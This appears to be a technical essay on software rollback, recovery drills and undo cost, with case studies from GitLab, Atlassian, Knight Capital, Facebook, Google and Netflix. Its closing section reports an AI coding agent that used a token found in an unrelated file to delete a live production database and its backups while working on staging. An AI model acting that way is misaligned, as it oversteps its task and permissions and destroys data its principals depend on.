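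Upgrade tests can still miss most upgrade failures. Four of the eight systems in Zhang and colleagues' study had them, including Cassandra, yet close to 80% of Cassandra's upgrade failures reached released software. The upgrade tests covered few situations because developers had written them separately from the much larger set of ordinary tests. Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs, had an upgrade test that accidentally skipped certain versions. If teams test upgrades this thinly, they probably test rollbacks even less. MongoDB's *Safe Software Deployments* claims that most companies test rollbacks only in production, where customers are already using the software. Its author bases this on three decades of experience and gives no figures.

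Rollback procedures may also lack an owner. A new feature has a team that wants it and a deadline, but its rollback procedure may have neither. Wednesday Wisdom describes a site where a technical writer watched several releases and found that nobody followed the official deployment process and everyone did something different, so there was no single procedure to reverse or test. Similarly, nobody at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, was responsible for testing its database backups before it needed them in 2017. The evidence for this cause is anecdotal, because the three bug studies do not record who was responsible for the faulty code.

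### Finding out beforehand what can be undone

It makes sense to test a rollback only if one exists. In *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, Weber and colleagues (2013) studied the commands administrators use to manage rented cloud machines, disks and networks. They described each command by its preconditions and effects, and had a program check whether other commands could always return the system to its earlier state. Deleting a virtual disk fails the check because no later command restores its contents. A tool can warn administrators before they run such a command. Where an undo is possible, planning software works out the sequence of commands.

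This check's formal guarantee covers only the description. If the description leaves out an effect, such as a network address that changes when a machine is recreated, the program can classify a command as reversible when users would disagree. The check also doesn't measure how long the undo takes.

In *Undo for Operators*, Brown and Patterson (2003) looked for a way to keep the legitimate later work that a restore erases. They built an email store that recorded each user action, such as delivering or deleting a message, in a form independent of the server's internal files. An operator could return the whole store to an earlier time, repair the fault, and then have the system replay the recorded actions, so that users kept their later work without the effects of the fault.

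Replay can contradict what people have already seen. If the repair is a virus filter, a message that someone read yesterday may be missing today, and the system leaves a note explaining why. This is acceptable for email because people tolerate some inconsistency in a mailbox, but it would be a poor remedy for a payment that has already left the bank. The design also depends on knowing every kind of user action in advance, which is manageable for an email protocol but much harder for a company's entire infrastructure.

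### Making recovery ordinary

The simplest way to test recovery code frequently is to make it part of normal operation. Candea and Fox (2003) proposed this in *Crash-Only Software*. A crash-only program has no separate shutdown procedure. Operators stop it by crashing it, and it always starts by running its recovery code. Faults in that code therefore show up at routine restarts instead of during an emergency.

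Crash-only design works best when a program keeps its important data in a separate store that survives the crash, but it does not help if those data are wrong. *Does The Cloud Need Stabilizing?* (2018) notes that corrupted state spread over several machines can persist after each of them restarts. The program in the cache example would restart perfectly and read "x" every time. Crash-only design also tests recovery only within one version, so it gives no evidence that an older version can read the current data.

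Amazon's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* applies similar reasoning to *fallback* paths, which a program uses only when its normal method fails. Such a path may sit unused for months and then receive the full load of a large service during an outage, when its faults do most damage. Amazon recommends making the normal path more reliable, or using both paths routinely so that both are exercised before an outage. Teams cannot rely on the first option alone in place of rollback, because some releases will always be bad. They can use rollback regularly, though this takes machine time and staff attention.

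*Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes how Amazon splits a format change into two releases. The first can read both the old and new formats but still writes the old one. Engineers install the second, which writes the new format, only after the first is running on every machine. If the second release fails, they can return to the first because it can read the new data. Once new data exist, they can't safely go back any further.

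Amazon checks this with *upgrade-downgrade testing*. Engineers upgrade a test system, let it run some work, return it to the previous version and check that it still works. The test covers the right-hand column of the table above, which ordinary upgrade tests leave out. MongoDB recommends a related sequence that starts on a *staging* system, a rehearsal copy of production. A team installs the release there, runs a short set of tests, rolls back and repeats them. It then reinstalls the release and runs the full tests before deploying to customers.

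Both methods need a staging system that resembles production. MongoDB's author warns that an incomplete rollback can leave debris in staging that makes later tests misleading, and recalls a team that erased and rebuilt its staging system every month. A rollback may also succeed ten minutes after an upgrade, with a few test records, but fail after three days of customer traffic, because rare kinds of data have accumulated by then. Teams can partly correct for this by replaying recorded traffic before they roll back, or by leaving the new version in staging for as long as they expect to want the option of rolling back in production.

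### Rolling back or fixing forward

Some engineers think it is usually better to fix a bad release with a new one than to roll it back, an approach they call *fixing forward*. In *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues make this case on behalf of Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running. They expect AI coding tools to greatly increase the number of changes, with some organisations aiming for four times as many. If dozens of changes have gone live since the last good version, rolling back removes all of them, possibly including security patches or fixes for other bugs. Google's engineers call this the "Intervening Pull Request Problem", after the requests through which programmers submit changes.

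A simple model shows how fast the risk can grow. Suppose that removing any one change has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, independently of the others. If $k$ changes have gone live since the last good version, the chance that a rollback causes harm is

$$1 - 0.99^k.$$

With 10 intervening changes this is about 10%, and with 40 it is 33%. A team goes from about 10% to 33% if it makes changes four times as often but takes just as long to notice a fault. It can lower the figure without new tools by reducing $k$, either by noticing faults sooner or by rolling back only the component that failed.

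For faults that engineers cannot isolate in this way, Google's engineers recommend *feature flags*, settings that switch a piece of code on or off while the program runs. Switching off one faulty feature leaves the other changes in place and can take effect almost at once. The engineers also propose that AI systems write and deploy small repairs automatically.

A feature flag is also a rollback path, and it too can go untested. It works only if programmers added it before the release and the code it switches back to still works with current data. If a faulty feature has already written a bad value to the cache, switching the feature off does not remove that value. Flags also multiply the states that need testing, since 20 independent on/off flags allow more than a million combinations.

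One reason to roll back is that customers have no working service while engineers look for a fix. Wednesday Wisdom tells how its author took charge of a weekly release and saw errors rise at once. He traced them to a few lines of code but did not know how to fix those lines, and the programmers who wrote them were asleep nine time zones away. He returned the site to the last good version. Colleagues objected that their finished work would have to wait a week, and vice presidents became involved, but the company later made rollback its default response. The dispute supports Google's premise that a rollback removes other people's changes, but in this case the rollback led to a missed deadline and gave users a working site.

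He adds that complex software often takes over an hour to build and then hours or days to deploy. Suppose a bad release on the shared router of the example service cuts off all 10,000 tenants. A 10-minute rollback would limit the outage to about 1,700 tenant-hours. A fix that takes one hour to build and two to deploy would result in 30,000, before counting the time to find and write it. The comparison holds only if the rollback works and can skip the gradual deployment that a new release needs. Engineers may have good reason to skip those stages because the old version, unlike an emergency fix, has already run in production.

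Fixes are also less reliable than they seem to the people writing them. *On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* warns that fixing a fault may be riskier than rolling back because programmers have little time to test the repair. More time alone does not solve this. In Gao and colleagues' data, developers took a median of 13 days to fix the crash-recovery bugs, but 12 of the 103 fixes were incomplete, and four of those introduced new bugs. Crash-recovery code is unusually difficult, so the proportion may be lower elsewhere, but an engineer working during an outage has minutes instead of days.

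AI systems could change this balance if they wrote good repairs quickly. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that two of Google's AI tools for diagnosing incidents reduced the time to bring an incident under control, one by 10% and the other by about 44%. They give no such figure for repairs that an AI system writes and deploys. Even if an AI system wrote a perfect repair in one minute, building and deploying it would still take three hours in the example. Google's engineers want to shorten those stages too, with automated checks that evaluate a new release faster than today's waiting periods allow. Until they can show that such checks catch bad repairs, rolling back to a recent version is safer if that version has already served customers, few changes have been made since, and the team has practised returning to it.

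## Restore times measured in drills, game days and chaos experiments

A rollback drill can test the 5-minute estimate for returning a cell to its original machines if the operators time the whole reversal, not just the script that carries it out. Large internet companies have run ambitious recovery tests for two decades, but many measure something other than undo time, such as whether a service survives losing one of its parts.

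### A timed rollback drill

The operators can rehearse the mistaken failover without harming anyone by setting up a test cell with copies of 500 tenants' data and sending it recorded customer traffic.

1. Choose the action, and write down how to reverse it, what counts as success and when to abandon the drill.
2. Record the starting state: the software version on each host, the traffic settings, and a checksum of the data (a short number that changes if the data change).
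3. Fail the cell over while the traffic is running, and start the clock at that moment.
4. Let the standby accept new orders until the engineer on call notices the fault from the usual alarms. Nobody tells her what changed.
5. Let her decide what to do and reverse the failover with the written procedure, while an observer notes every step she has to improvise.
6. Compare the old records with the checksum and the new orders with the recorded traffic, then place a few test orders. Stop the clock only when all these checks pass.
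7. Log the time of every stage, including failed attempts.

The resulting record might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Time to detect | 11 minutes |
| Time to decide | 6 minutes |
| Time to execute | 9 minutes, including 4 spent finding a valid password |
| Time to verify | 14 minutes |
| Data lost | 3 of 2,400 new orders, which nobody copied back from the standby |
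| Tenants touched | 500 simulated tenants, no customers |
| Manual steps | 7, of which 2 were missing from the procedure |
| Failures | Expired password in the script |

The script took 5 minutes, as the operators had expected, but the whole undo took 40. The impact of a real mistake that took as long to undo would be 333 tenant-hours instead of 42. The separate times also help the operators decide what to improve, since even an instant script would save only 5 of the 40 minutes.

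GitLab's *[GSTG] FY27-Q2 Gitaly DR Gameday* is a published plan for a drill scheduled for 14 July 2026. The drill rehearses the loss of one zone of the cloud provider's data centres, using the staging copies of the servers that store customers' code. Engineers note the start time and the checksum of one stored project, stop the servers, take snapshots of their disks and confirm that the project is unreachable. They build new servers in another zone from the snapshots, which takes 10 to 20 minutes. After a line in the plan marked "point of no return", they connect the service to the new servers, create a test project and compare checksums. They allow 90 minutes for the drill, with about 30 minutes of downtime.

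The plan includes warnings about checks that could mislead. Many staging projects are empty, so engineers must choose one with some content for the checksum. They must also make sure the new disks come from the snapshots they just took, because the system may select a later, zero-byte automatic snapshot.

This drill times the restore but gives no realistic achieved recovery point, because the engineers stop the servers before taking the snapshots to avoid losing data. In a sudden outage, they would have to use whatever older snapshot existed. They also start timing when they begin the procedure, so the result leaves out the time to notice an outage and decide what to do. The plan is least specific about a drill that fails after the point of no return, when engineers are to follow the earlier steps to "revert or stabilize the environment".

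### Fault injection at Netflix

*Fault injection*, the method behind chaos experiments, tests whether a service survives a fault. A failover drill tests whether staff or software can move work to other machines, and how fast. Teams can measure undo time only by timing a rollback or restore drill, or by timing the return to the original machines in a failover drill.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes how Netflix automated fault injection on its live service. Its example tests the hypothesis that people can still start videos when the service that remembers where each viewer stopped watching fails. Netflix's platform picks 1% of users at random for the experiment and another 1% for comparison, and sends each group to its own small copy of the servers that call the service. If there are 180 such servers, each copy gets two. Requests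 from the experimental group carry an instruction that makes every call to the service fail, and the platform compares how many videos the two groups start.

Several rules limit the harm from Netflix's chaos experiments. Experiments run only on weekdays from 9 to 5, when engineers are at work. Together, the experiments running at any one time may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any of the company's three regions, and none may run while engineers are moving traffic out of a troubled region. The platform also stops an experiment early if it detects too much harm to viewers.

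An automatic stop needs recent data. A similar experiment on 1% of the example service would involve 100 tenants. If all 100 were cut off and the platform stopped the experiment after one minute, the harm would be less than 2 tenant-hours. Netflix's main monitoring data are typically five minutes old, and waiting for them would raise the harm to about 8 tenant-hours. The platform therefore counts successful and failed video starts through a separate channel that reports every second.

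Even with fast data, the stop is imperfect. One faulty device that keeps retrying can produce enough errors to look like a widespread problem, so Basiri and colleagues had to raise the error threshold substantially. The stop can also fail to trigger when a rare device has a real problem. If one brand of television accounts for a tiny share of viewers, all of its owners could lose service without visibly changing the total.

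The experiments revealed wrongly set timeouts and services that mattered more than their owners had thought, but they did not cover every kind of failure. In one experiment, the rest of the system coped when calls to a service returned errors. The experiment had not simulated a fault that occurred in a Netflix incident, when the directory of running servers listed none for that service.

None of this measures undo time, because engineers have nothing to restore when an experiment ends. The platform stops attaching the instruction to requests, and the service whose failure it simulated has been running all along.

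### Game days at Amazon and Google

Netflix's platform tests software, while game days also test the people who respond to failures. Jesse Robbins, who had trained as a firefighter, created Amazon's game days in the early 2000s. USENIX's *GameDay*, an account of a talk he gave, describes them as large-scale fault injection across critical systems. In some exercises Amazon actually switched off a data centre. Staff had months to prepare but did not know which site would go down or exactly when. The exercises exposed hidden failures, such as monitoring tools that went down with the systems they were supposed to watch.

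Google's site reliability engineers founded a similar programme, Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) describes it as an annual exercise that lasts several days and involves hundreds of staff. The organisers break live systems and bar experts and managers from helping, to test how everyone else copes without them.

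Google once simulated an earthquake by shutting down a data centre near its headquarters and disconnecting the headquarters campus. Some teams had planned to move their services to their own workstations, which were on that campus. The outage also disrupted authentication and locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere had to take over the alerts, but staff could not redirect them because that depended on a system affected by the outage.

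Drills also exposed faults outside the software. When Google first tested its emergency communications plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. At the next drill more than 100 people found it, but the call could hold only 40. In a simulated long power cut, a data centre needed diesel for its generators and the staff did not know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so one employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

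These faults delay both the decision to act and the work itself, and testing only a recovery script would have missed them. Krishnan gives no recovery times, so it is unclear how much the delays would have added to a real outage. She has also described another test, in which Google's staff switched off a data centre and found it harder to restore than to shut down. Many machines would not come back online, and it took a night and a day to discover that the system had run out of network addresses to assign. A drill that ended once the data centre was off and its work had moved elsewhere would not have revealed the address shortage.

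Several of Google's recovery arrangements depended on systems that the disaster had disabled. An incident account published by @Scale, a conference series on large computer systems, describes how some engineers prepared for this problem. Before the incident, they had tested a way to start recovery programs outside their normal control system. They believe the incident would have been substantially worse without it, though they had no similar incident for comparison.

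### Timed returns at Facebook

*Maelstrom* (Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues, 2018) describes a Facebook system that *drains* a data centre by redirecting its traffic to other sites, and later brings the traffic back. Facebook timed both operations. Each service has a list of tasks with rules about their order. For example, the system must redirect users' requests before it cuts off the internal services that answer them. Draining all user-facing traffic from one site takes 79 tasks, and returning it takes 68.

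Facebook runs drain tests every week on live traffic. Each quarter it also runs a stricter *storm test*, which stops data replication and isolates the site from the network. Regular testing made draining much faster. The first drain tests covered only the web servers and took more than 10 hours, with many interruptions. By 2018, Facebook could drain all user-facing traffic from any site in under 40 minutes.

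Veeraraghavan and colleagues also report times from a real disaster in which Facebook drained an entire data centre and refilled it after the repair.

| Traffic | Draining | Returning |
|---|---|---|
| Web traffic | 10 minutes | 50 minutes |
| All services, including internal ones | 110 minutes | 120 minutes |

Returning the web traffic took five times as long as draining it. Drained traffic is spread across many sites, but returning traffic must all be handled by a single site whose caches no longer hold recent data. The reversal as a whole took about as long as the original action, but an operator who assumed the same of the web traffic would have badly underestimated its return time.

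The long return probably did users little harm, because other sites could serve them in the meantime, if a little more slowly. But after the mistaken failover in the running example, tenants may have to wait for proper service. Undo time is therefore not always a good guide to undo cost.

Returning traffic can also cause new faults, which a test that times only the drain would miss. In one drain test, operators brought web traffic back at minute 55 while a service it depended on was still drained. Errors rose with the traffic and continued until the operators restored that service at minute 375. After a real network failure, a storage system began catching up on missed updates at over ten times its normal rate, which filled the network and delayed other services. Facebook then set network limits for such recoveries.

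Drains can save time in software failures too. When a configuration change crashed Facebook's search servers in one data centre, staff noticed within 2 minutes and drained the service in 7. Finding the cause took 20 minutes. Veeraraghavan and colleagues estimate that draining shortened the impact by about 60%, which matches a comparison of the 9 minutes to detect and drain with the 22 minutes to detect and diagnose. The 22 minutes exclude the time for reverting or repairing the fault, so the real saving may have been larger. But Facebook fixes most service incidents by reverting the faulty change, which can be faster than a drain.

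### Restore times at GitLab

GitLab is one of the few companies to publish a running log of its drill times. Its *Disaster Recovery Practice* lists compliance among the reasons for the drills and assigns each component's procedure to a team once a quarter. The table shows total durations for 2025 and 2026 from GitLab's *Measuring Recovery Activities*.

| Component | Environment | Minutes, oldest drill first |
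|---|---|---|
| Traffic routing | Staging | 82, 45, 85, 42 |
| Database | Staging | 72 |
| Machines that manage customers' automated jobs | Production | 49, 41, 41, 23 |
| Code storage | Staging | 255 |

The 255 minutes come from a January 2026 drill in which the new servers had trouble starting. Creating them took 76 minutes, compared with 14 to 18 in the 2024 staging drills. Those earlier drills took 75 to 127 minutes in total, and the slower server creation accounts for only about an hour of the difference.

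When machines work well, they account for little of the restore time. In a code storage drill in October 2024, creating and starting the slowest server took at most 21 of 98 minutes. The rest went to other parts of the procedure, including preparing change requests and connecting to staging. Experience probably matters too. A traffic routing drill took 53 minutes in August 2024 but 90 in October, when someone from outside the operations team ran it for the first time.

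The durations are not fully comparable because the engineers did not always time the same thing. For most of the storage drills, they timed from when a change was marked "in progress" to when it was marked "complete". For the last two drills on the job machines, they stopped timing when the machines appeared on a monitoring dashboard, and they created no new machines. The fall from 49 to 23 minutes therefore does not necessarily mean that recovery became twice as fast.

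During a GitLab traffic routing drill in January 2026, the engineer running it lost a few hours to problems with a personal computer and unrelated failures in the deployment system. GitLab excluded those hours and recorded 85 minutes. Excluding them makes sense for tracking whether the procedure is improving, but customers in a real outage would have waited the extra hours. To measure undo cost, the log should include both the 85 minutes and the total time with the delays.

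GitLab's target for recovering from the loss of a zone was 2 hours in its 2024 financial year and zero minutes in the next, according to an archived page from GitLab. At that point GitLab had never simulated the loss of a full zone, and it based its estimates on the assumption that engineers could restore all services in parallel. If they could, recovery would take just over 4 hours based on the latest drill times in the table, which is the time for the slowest component. The same restores would take about 6 hours 30 minutes if done one after another. Actual recovery could take anywhere between the two, since parallel restores compete for staff and shared resources. One database drill in 2024 ran late because it reached the limit on disk snapshots, and several restores at once could reach that limit sooner.

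Between game days, GitLab automatically restores its main databases from backup every day and checks them with queries. It also restores one randomly chosen code storage snapshot every hour and looks for recent changes. These hourly tests total 300, the number needed earlier for a 1% upper limit on the failure rate, in less than two weeks, though they share software and so are not fully independent. They do not connect customers to the restored copy, so they show that a snapshot is readable but not how soon a customer could use it.

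### Why drills tend to understate undo cost

People respond faster when they know a drill is coming. GitLab announces its storage drill a week ahead, and the engineer on call must approve it on the day. This practically removes the time to detect and decide, which made up 17 of the 40 minutes in the invented record above. Google instead withholds the timing. In the exercise Krishnan describes as the most recent, the organisers took down data centre clusters and offices without notice, and staff resolved most scenarios painlessly. Even then, the right people were immediately available because the whole company was taking part.

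Netflix runs its experiments only during business hours, which cover 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so they never run in the remaining 76%, when fewer people are around to help. Facebook tests at both peak and quiet times of day. Time of day also affects how long a restore takes. If daytime customer traffic uses 40% of the backup system's capacity, a batch that takes 5 hours to copy at night would take more than 8 during the day.

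Testing at a smaller scale causes a similar error. In October 2024, GitLab created replacement servers for code storage on staging in 14 minutes, but needed 39 minutes for 45 of them in production six days later. Staging understated even this mechanical step by a factor of almost three. In production drills such as GitLab's *[GPRD] Gitaly DR Gameday Zonal Restore*, engineers build the new servers, check and time them, and then remove them without connecting customers. These drills use realistic numbers of machines but omit the switchover, which the staging drills include at a smaller scale. Adding the two sets of times gives a better estimate than either alone, but it still leaves out any fault that appears only when real customers move.

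Most drills also begin with a healthy system. GitLab shuts its servers down in an orderly way, and Facebook's drain tests normally return traffic to an undamaged site. Operators can imitate the damage from a failed release by stopping an upgrade partway, letting traffic run for a few hours and then asking someone to reverse the upgrade. They should use a separate copy of the system, because the drill may leave the data in a state that nobody can repair.

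Operators are least likely to drill the actions that are hardest to undo. Netflix's platform will not run a failure experiment on a component that has no fallback, or whose failure is known to stop viewers from starting videos. Google exempts services that its staff already know would not survive a test. These exemptions are a reasonable way to protect customers, but they inflate the success rate. Suppose operators have 100 kinds of action, exempt 20 as too dangerous to drill, and reverse 76 of the other 80. Their drill success rate is 95%, but they have shown that they can reverse only 76% of their actions. Google avoids this problem by counting an exempt service as having already failed.

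Drills can do harm. According to Krishnan, DiRT caused accidental outages and sometimes cost Google revenue. Every DiRT test therefore needs a plan for reverting it and a review by technical staff from several teams. A command centre monitors all the tests and steps in when one goes wrong. When Facebook adds a service to its system, it begins with small drains and enlarges them until full drains are routine.

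Practitioners disagree about whether the realism of testing in production justifies the risk. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of writing on chaos engineering, cites Haber's argument that the real benefit comes from testing in production, because test environments behave so differently. It also cites Green, who suggests using isolated or pre-production environments to protect users. The review favours production if engineers can control the fault, and advises them to test at quiet times or when they can restore the system quickly. This last condition is circular for undo cost, because the drill is supposed to measure how quickly they can restore the system. A team that has never timed a restore should practise on a separate copy of the system first, and move to production once the restore times are short and stable.

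Even a production drill has to leave out some effects. In a drill of the mistaken failover, the operators would block the payment reminders or send them to test addresses. They could count the wrong reminders a real mistake would have sent, but not the customers who would have paid a bill twice.

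## Incidents in which stated recovery objectives met reality

Real failures include the parts of undo cost that drills leave out. Six well-known incidents show both what people assumed about recovery and what they achieved. Recovery went worse than expected in four of them. In the other two, both caused by AI agents, data that at first seemed lost turned out to be recoverable.

### Backups that nobody had tried to restore

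On the evening of 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab meant to empty the data directory of a standby database but emptied that of the main one. About 300 gigabytes were gone by the time the engineer noticed and stopped the command. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes four procedures that could in principle have brought the data back:

- A daily backup went to cloud storage, but the storage was empty. The backup program belonged to version 9.2 of the database software and the database ran version 9.6, so the program stopped with an error. It sent warnings by email, which the receiving server rejected because they lacked the required authentication.
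- The cloud provider offered disk snapshots. GitLab had not switched them on for its database servers because it assumed that its other backups were sufficient.
- The standby held a second copy until engineers wiped it that same evening, while trying to repair the replication.
- A daily snapshot supplied the staging system with realistic data. This one worked, though nobody had intended it for disaster recovery.

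The earlier calculation for two undo routes allowed for a single fault that breaks both. GitLab's routes were linked in another way. The company did not use disk snapshots because it trusted backups that nobody had tested.

About six hours before the deletion, an engineer had happened to take an extra snapshot by hand to test a way of spreading the database load. GitLab restored that snapshot but lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. It later rebuilt the projects in a basic form from code that it stored separately. Without the snapshot, GitLab would have lost almost 24 hours of data. The six-hour recovery point was better than a working daily backup guarantees, so anyone who saw only that figure would have concluded that the backups were working.

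The restore was slow because the snapshot was on cheap staging disks, which the cloud provider limited to about 60 megabits a second. Dividing the data by the throughput, as in the restore-time formula, gives

$$\frac{300 \times 10^9 \times 8}{60 \times 10^6} = 40{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 11 \text{ hours.}$$

The copy took around 18 hours. The most likely explanation is that 300 gigabytes is the amount deleted, and the database was larger. At 60 megabits a second, about 490 gigabytes can be copied in 18 hours. The disks may also have been slower than the stated limit. An engineer who calculated the copy time from 300 gigabytes and 60 megabits a second during the outage would have promised the service back seven hours too early.

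After the copying, engineers still had to recover webhooks (automatic messages to other programs) from a second copy, because the staging procedure strips them out. They also moved the database's counters forward by 100,000 so that new records would not reuse the numbers of lost ones. By GitLab's timeline, they finished about 18 and a half hours after the deletion. Detection took hardly any of that time, because the engineer recognised the mistake almost at once.

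In 2022 the director of South Korea's National Information Resources Service, which runs the government's computers, said the agency could recover within three hours if it lost its data centre in Daejeon. A battery fire there on 26 September 2025 put hundreds of systems out of service. The Interior Ministry first counted 647 and later raised the count to 709. Two weeks after the fire, roughly a third were running again. The fire had destroyed 96 systems outright, and the government expected to need about four weeks to rebuild them at another site in Daegu. Having a copy of the data was not enough for a quick recovery, because someone still had to find and prepare machines to run the systems.

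One system, the G-Drive where officials kept their working files, had no copy elsewhere. The ministry said its 858 terabytes were too much to back up externally. Size alone is a weak reason, because at 500 megabytes a second, the speed of the example service's backup system, a full copy would take about 20 days, and later backups would only need to include changes. Restoring the data at that speed would also have taken about 20 days, which is far better than having no backup to restore.

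### From one site to hundreds

Atlassian, which sells project management software, took up to two weeks to restore customer sites it had deleted by mistake in April 2022, even though its backups worked. (A *site* holds all the Atlassian products that a customer uses under one address.) Staff meant to remove an old app from the sites, but the team requesting the removal supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app's, and the deletion interface accepted either without a warning. On 5 April a script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers in 23 minutes.

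Atlassian (2022) explains why its checks missed the error. Reviewers examined which function the script called but not the list of identifiers. The staging test could not expose wrong identifiers because none of the identifiers on the list existed in staging. A first run on 30 live sites succeeded because someone had collected the identifiers for those sites before the misunderstanding. The full run used a different list, so the first run gave no warning about it.

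Monitoring raised no alarm either, because the script used the standard procedure for deleting a site. The first customer complained after 8 minutes, when the script still had 15 minutes to run. If the script deleted sites at an even pace, it had deleted about 300 by then, and stopping it then would have saved nearly 600. Staff did not connect the complaint with the script until more than an hour later.

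Atlassian met its recovery point objective (RPO) of one hour. It could restore its databases to any moment in the previous 30 days and chose a point five minutes before the deletions. For 57 customers restored early on, staff had retrieved some older backups by hand, and an audit later found that data were missing. Atlassian then recovered the missing data.

Atlassian missed its recovery time objective (RTO). Constellation Research's *Atlassian Outage*, written while customers were still waiting, gives the RTO as 6 hours for the top tier. The first customers regained access on 8 April, three days after Atlassian deleted their sites, and the last on 18 April, making the outage 14 days long, or 56 times the objective.

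Atlassian regularly tested failover between data centre zones, which typically takes one or two minutes, and it could restore a single database or a single deleted site. But each database held the records of many customers, most of whom were still working, and restoring a whole database would have erased their work since the backup. Engineers therefore had to extract each affected customer's records from the backups and insert them into live databases, and they had no automated way to do this for hundreds of sites.

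Atlassian's engineers first created a new site for every deleted one. Each new site had new identifiers, so they had to replace the old ones in records throughout Atlassian's systems and in other companies' apps. This method had about 70 steps, mostly in sequence, and took about 48 hours for each batch of sites even after improvements. At that rate the restoration would have taken three weeks. On 9 April engineers proposed recreating the deleted records under their old identifiers instead. This removed over half of the steps, allowed many of the others to run at the same time and took about 12 hours for a site.

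The second method restored 771 sites between 14 and 17 April, or roughly 190 a day. The first had restored 112 since 5 April, or roughly 11 a day. However, those 112 sites had 53% of the affected users, so the second method was only a little more than twice as fast when measured in users. The early days also included working out what to do, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new method.

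The batch formula does not allow for a change of procedure partway through. Atlassian's change shortened the outage, but engineers had to rewrite scripts, repeat validation work and run both methods side by side for a while. Five days passed between the proposal and the first restorations by the new method. A drill with a few hundred artificial sites might have exposed the problem with identifiers before the outage.

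The deletion affected only about 0.4% of Atlassian's customers, a small blast radius as a share, but the harm was large because the outage lasted so long. The 771 sites restored from 14 April onwards had each been down for more than eight and a half days, for a total of at least 160,000 site-hours. If Atlassian had restored all 883 sites in 6 hours, the total would have been about 5,300.

During the recovery, Atlassian stopped all code changes across its engineering teams and assigned more than 450 support engineers to check restored sites. The script had also erased customers' contact details. Most affected customers could not report the loss of their site through the support form because it required a valid site address.

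### Atlassian's later exercises

After the incident, Atlassian promised quarterly exercises, beginning in the last quarter of 2022 with a simulated deletion as large as the one in April. In a later update, it reported a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through a scenario, and scheduled hands-on restoration of artificial sites for the following quarter.

In March 2023 Atlassian held another tabletop exercise, on the loss of its entire internal platform. According to its account of the programme, 40 representatives of 26 teams worked for 8 hours and covered six and a half simulated days of recovery. The programme dealt with circular dependencies like those Google's drills had exposed. For example, the system that installed Atlassian's services needed a store of software packages, but that same system installed the store. If both went down together, neither could be recovered. Fire drills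 also showed that the code for rebuilding the network was in a system many layers above the network.

Atlassian spent several years removing such loops. It also built a separate platform for government customers from scratch, which is some evidence that it could rebuild the original. But building an empty platform does not test whether Atlassian can restore customers' data. None of these accounts gives a time for restoring hundreds of sites, so they can't show whether Atlassian would now meet its objective. Atlassian still promises an RTO of 6 hours and an RPO of one hour on its resilience page.

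The same page excludes destructive changes that customers make themselves, such as deleting a project or overwriting fields with a script. A customer whose own agent makes such a mistake can't count on the 6 hours. Atlassian may be more generous in practice, since its 2022 review mentions regularly restoring data for customers who had deleted it themselves.

A simpler measure may have done more to lower the undo cost. Atlassian designed a *delayed deletion* that suspends a site for 14 days before erasing it. If the deletion was a mistake, staff only need to lift the suspension. Customers still lose access until then, so the harm depends mainly on how soon someone notices the mistake.

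### A rollback that spread the fault

Knight Capital, an American stock trading firm, easily removed its new software on 1 August 2012, but doing so made matters worse. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in an October 2013 order. Knight had prepared new order-routing software for its eight servers, but a technician forgot to install it on one. The new software used a marker in customers' orders that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left the code in place.

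When the market opened, marked orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted the shares already traded, and nobody had tested Power Peg afterwards. As a result, it kept sending orders without stopping.

Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked. Marked orders that arrived afterward activated Power Peg on those servers too. If the orders were spread evenly, the rollback exposed eight times as many of them to the fault. Knight made over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million.

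The previous version had run without trouble the day before, but it had not received the new marked orders. Knight rolled its software back to that version while the incoming orders were still marked. The failure in the cache example was similar. A version's record in production is evidence of its safety only for the inputs it received there. A rollback drill at Knight would have caught this fault only if the test traffic had included marked orders.

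### Wrong beliefs about what can be undone

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, kept its database with the cloud provider Railway. On 24 April 2026 (the date in the AI Incident Database's *Jer Crane* entry), an AI coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, found a credential mismatch while working on the company's staging system. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume that turned out to hold the live database. The backups were on the same volume and were deleted too. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* quotes him as saying that he had created the token to manage web domains and did not know it also allowed deletions.

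Whether a deleted Railway volume could be recovered depended on how it was deleted. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that users could recover a volume for 48 hours after deleting it through the website. The API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. Before that change, a list that marked "delete volume" as reversible would have been correct only for deletions through the website.

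Reports conflict on how much data PocketOS got back. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, writes that the company had a usable backup from three months earlier and permanently lost everything since. In his first post, written before Railway recovered the data, Crane also called the three-month-old copy his most recent recoverable backup. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes his later announcement that Railway had recovered the data and describes the recovery as "apparently in full". Abdelwahab also writes that the customer has all its data again.

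The later accounts that the data was recovered are more credible because the founder, who had publicly attacked Railway, agrees with the company about this. Neither has published a check that every record was restored. Railway restored the data from "disaster backups" that it keeps offsite for events such as fires. The customer could not see these backups, and the deletion had made the ordinary ones look unavailable on the website.

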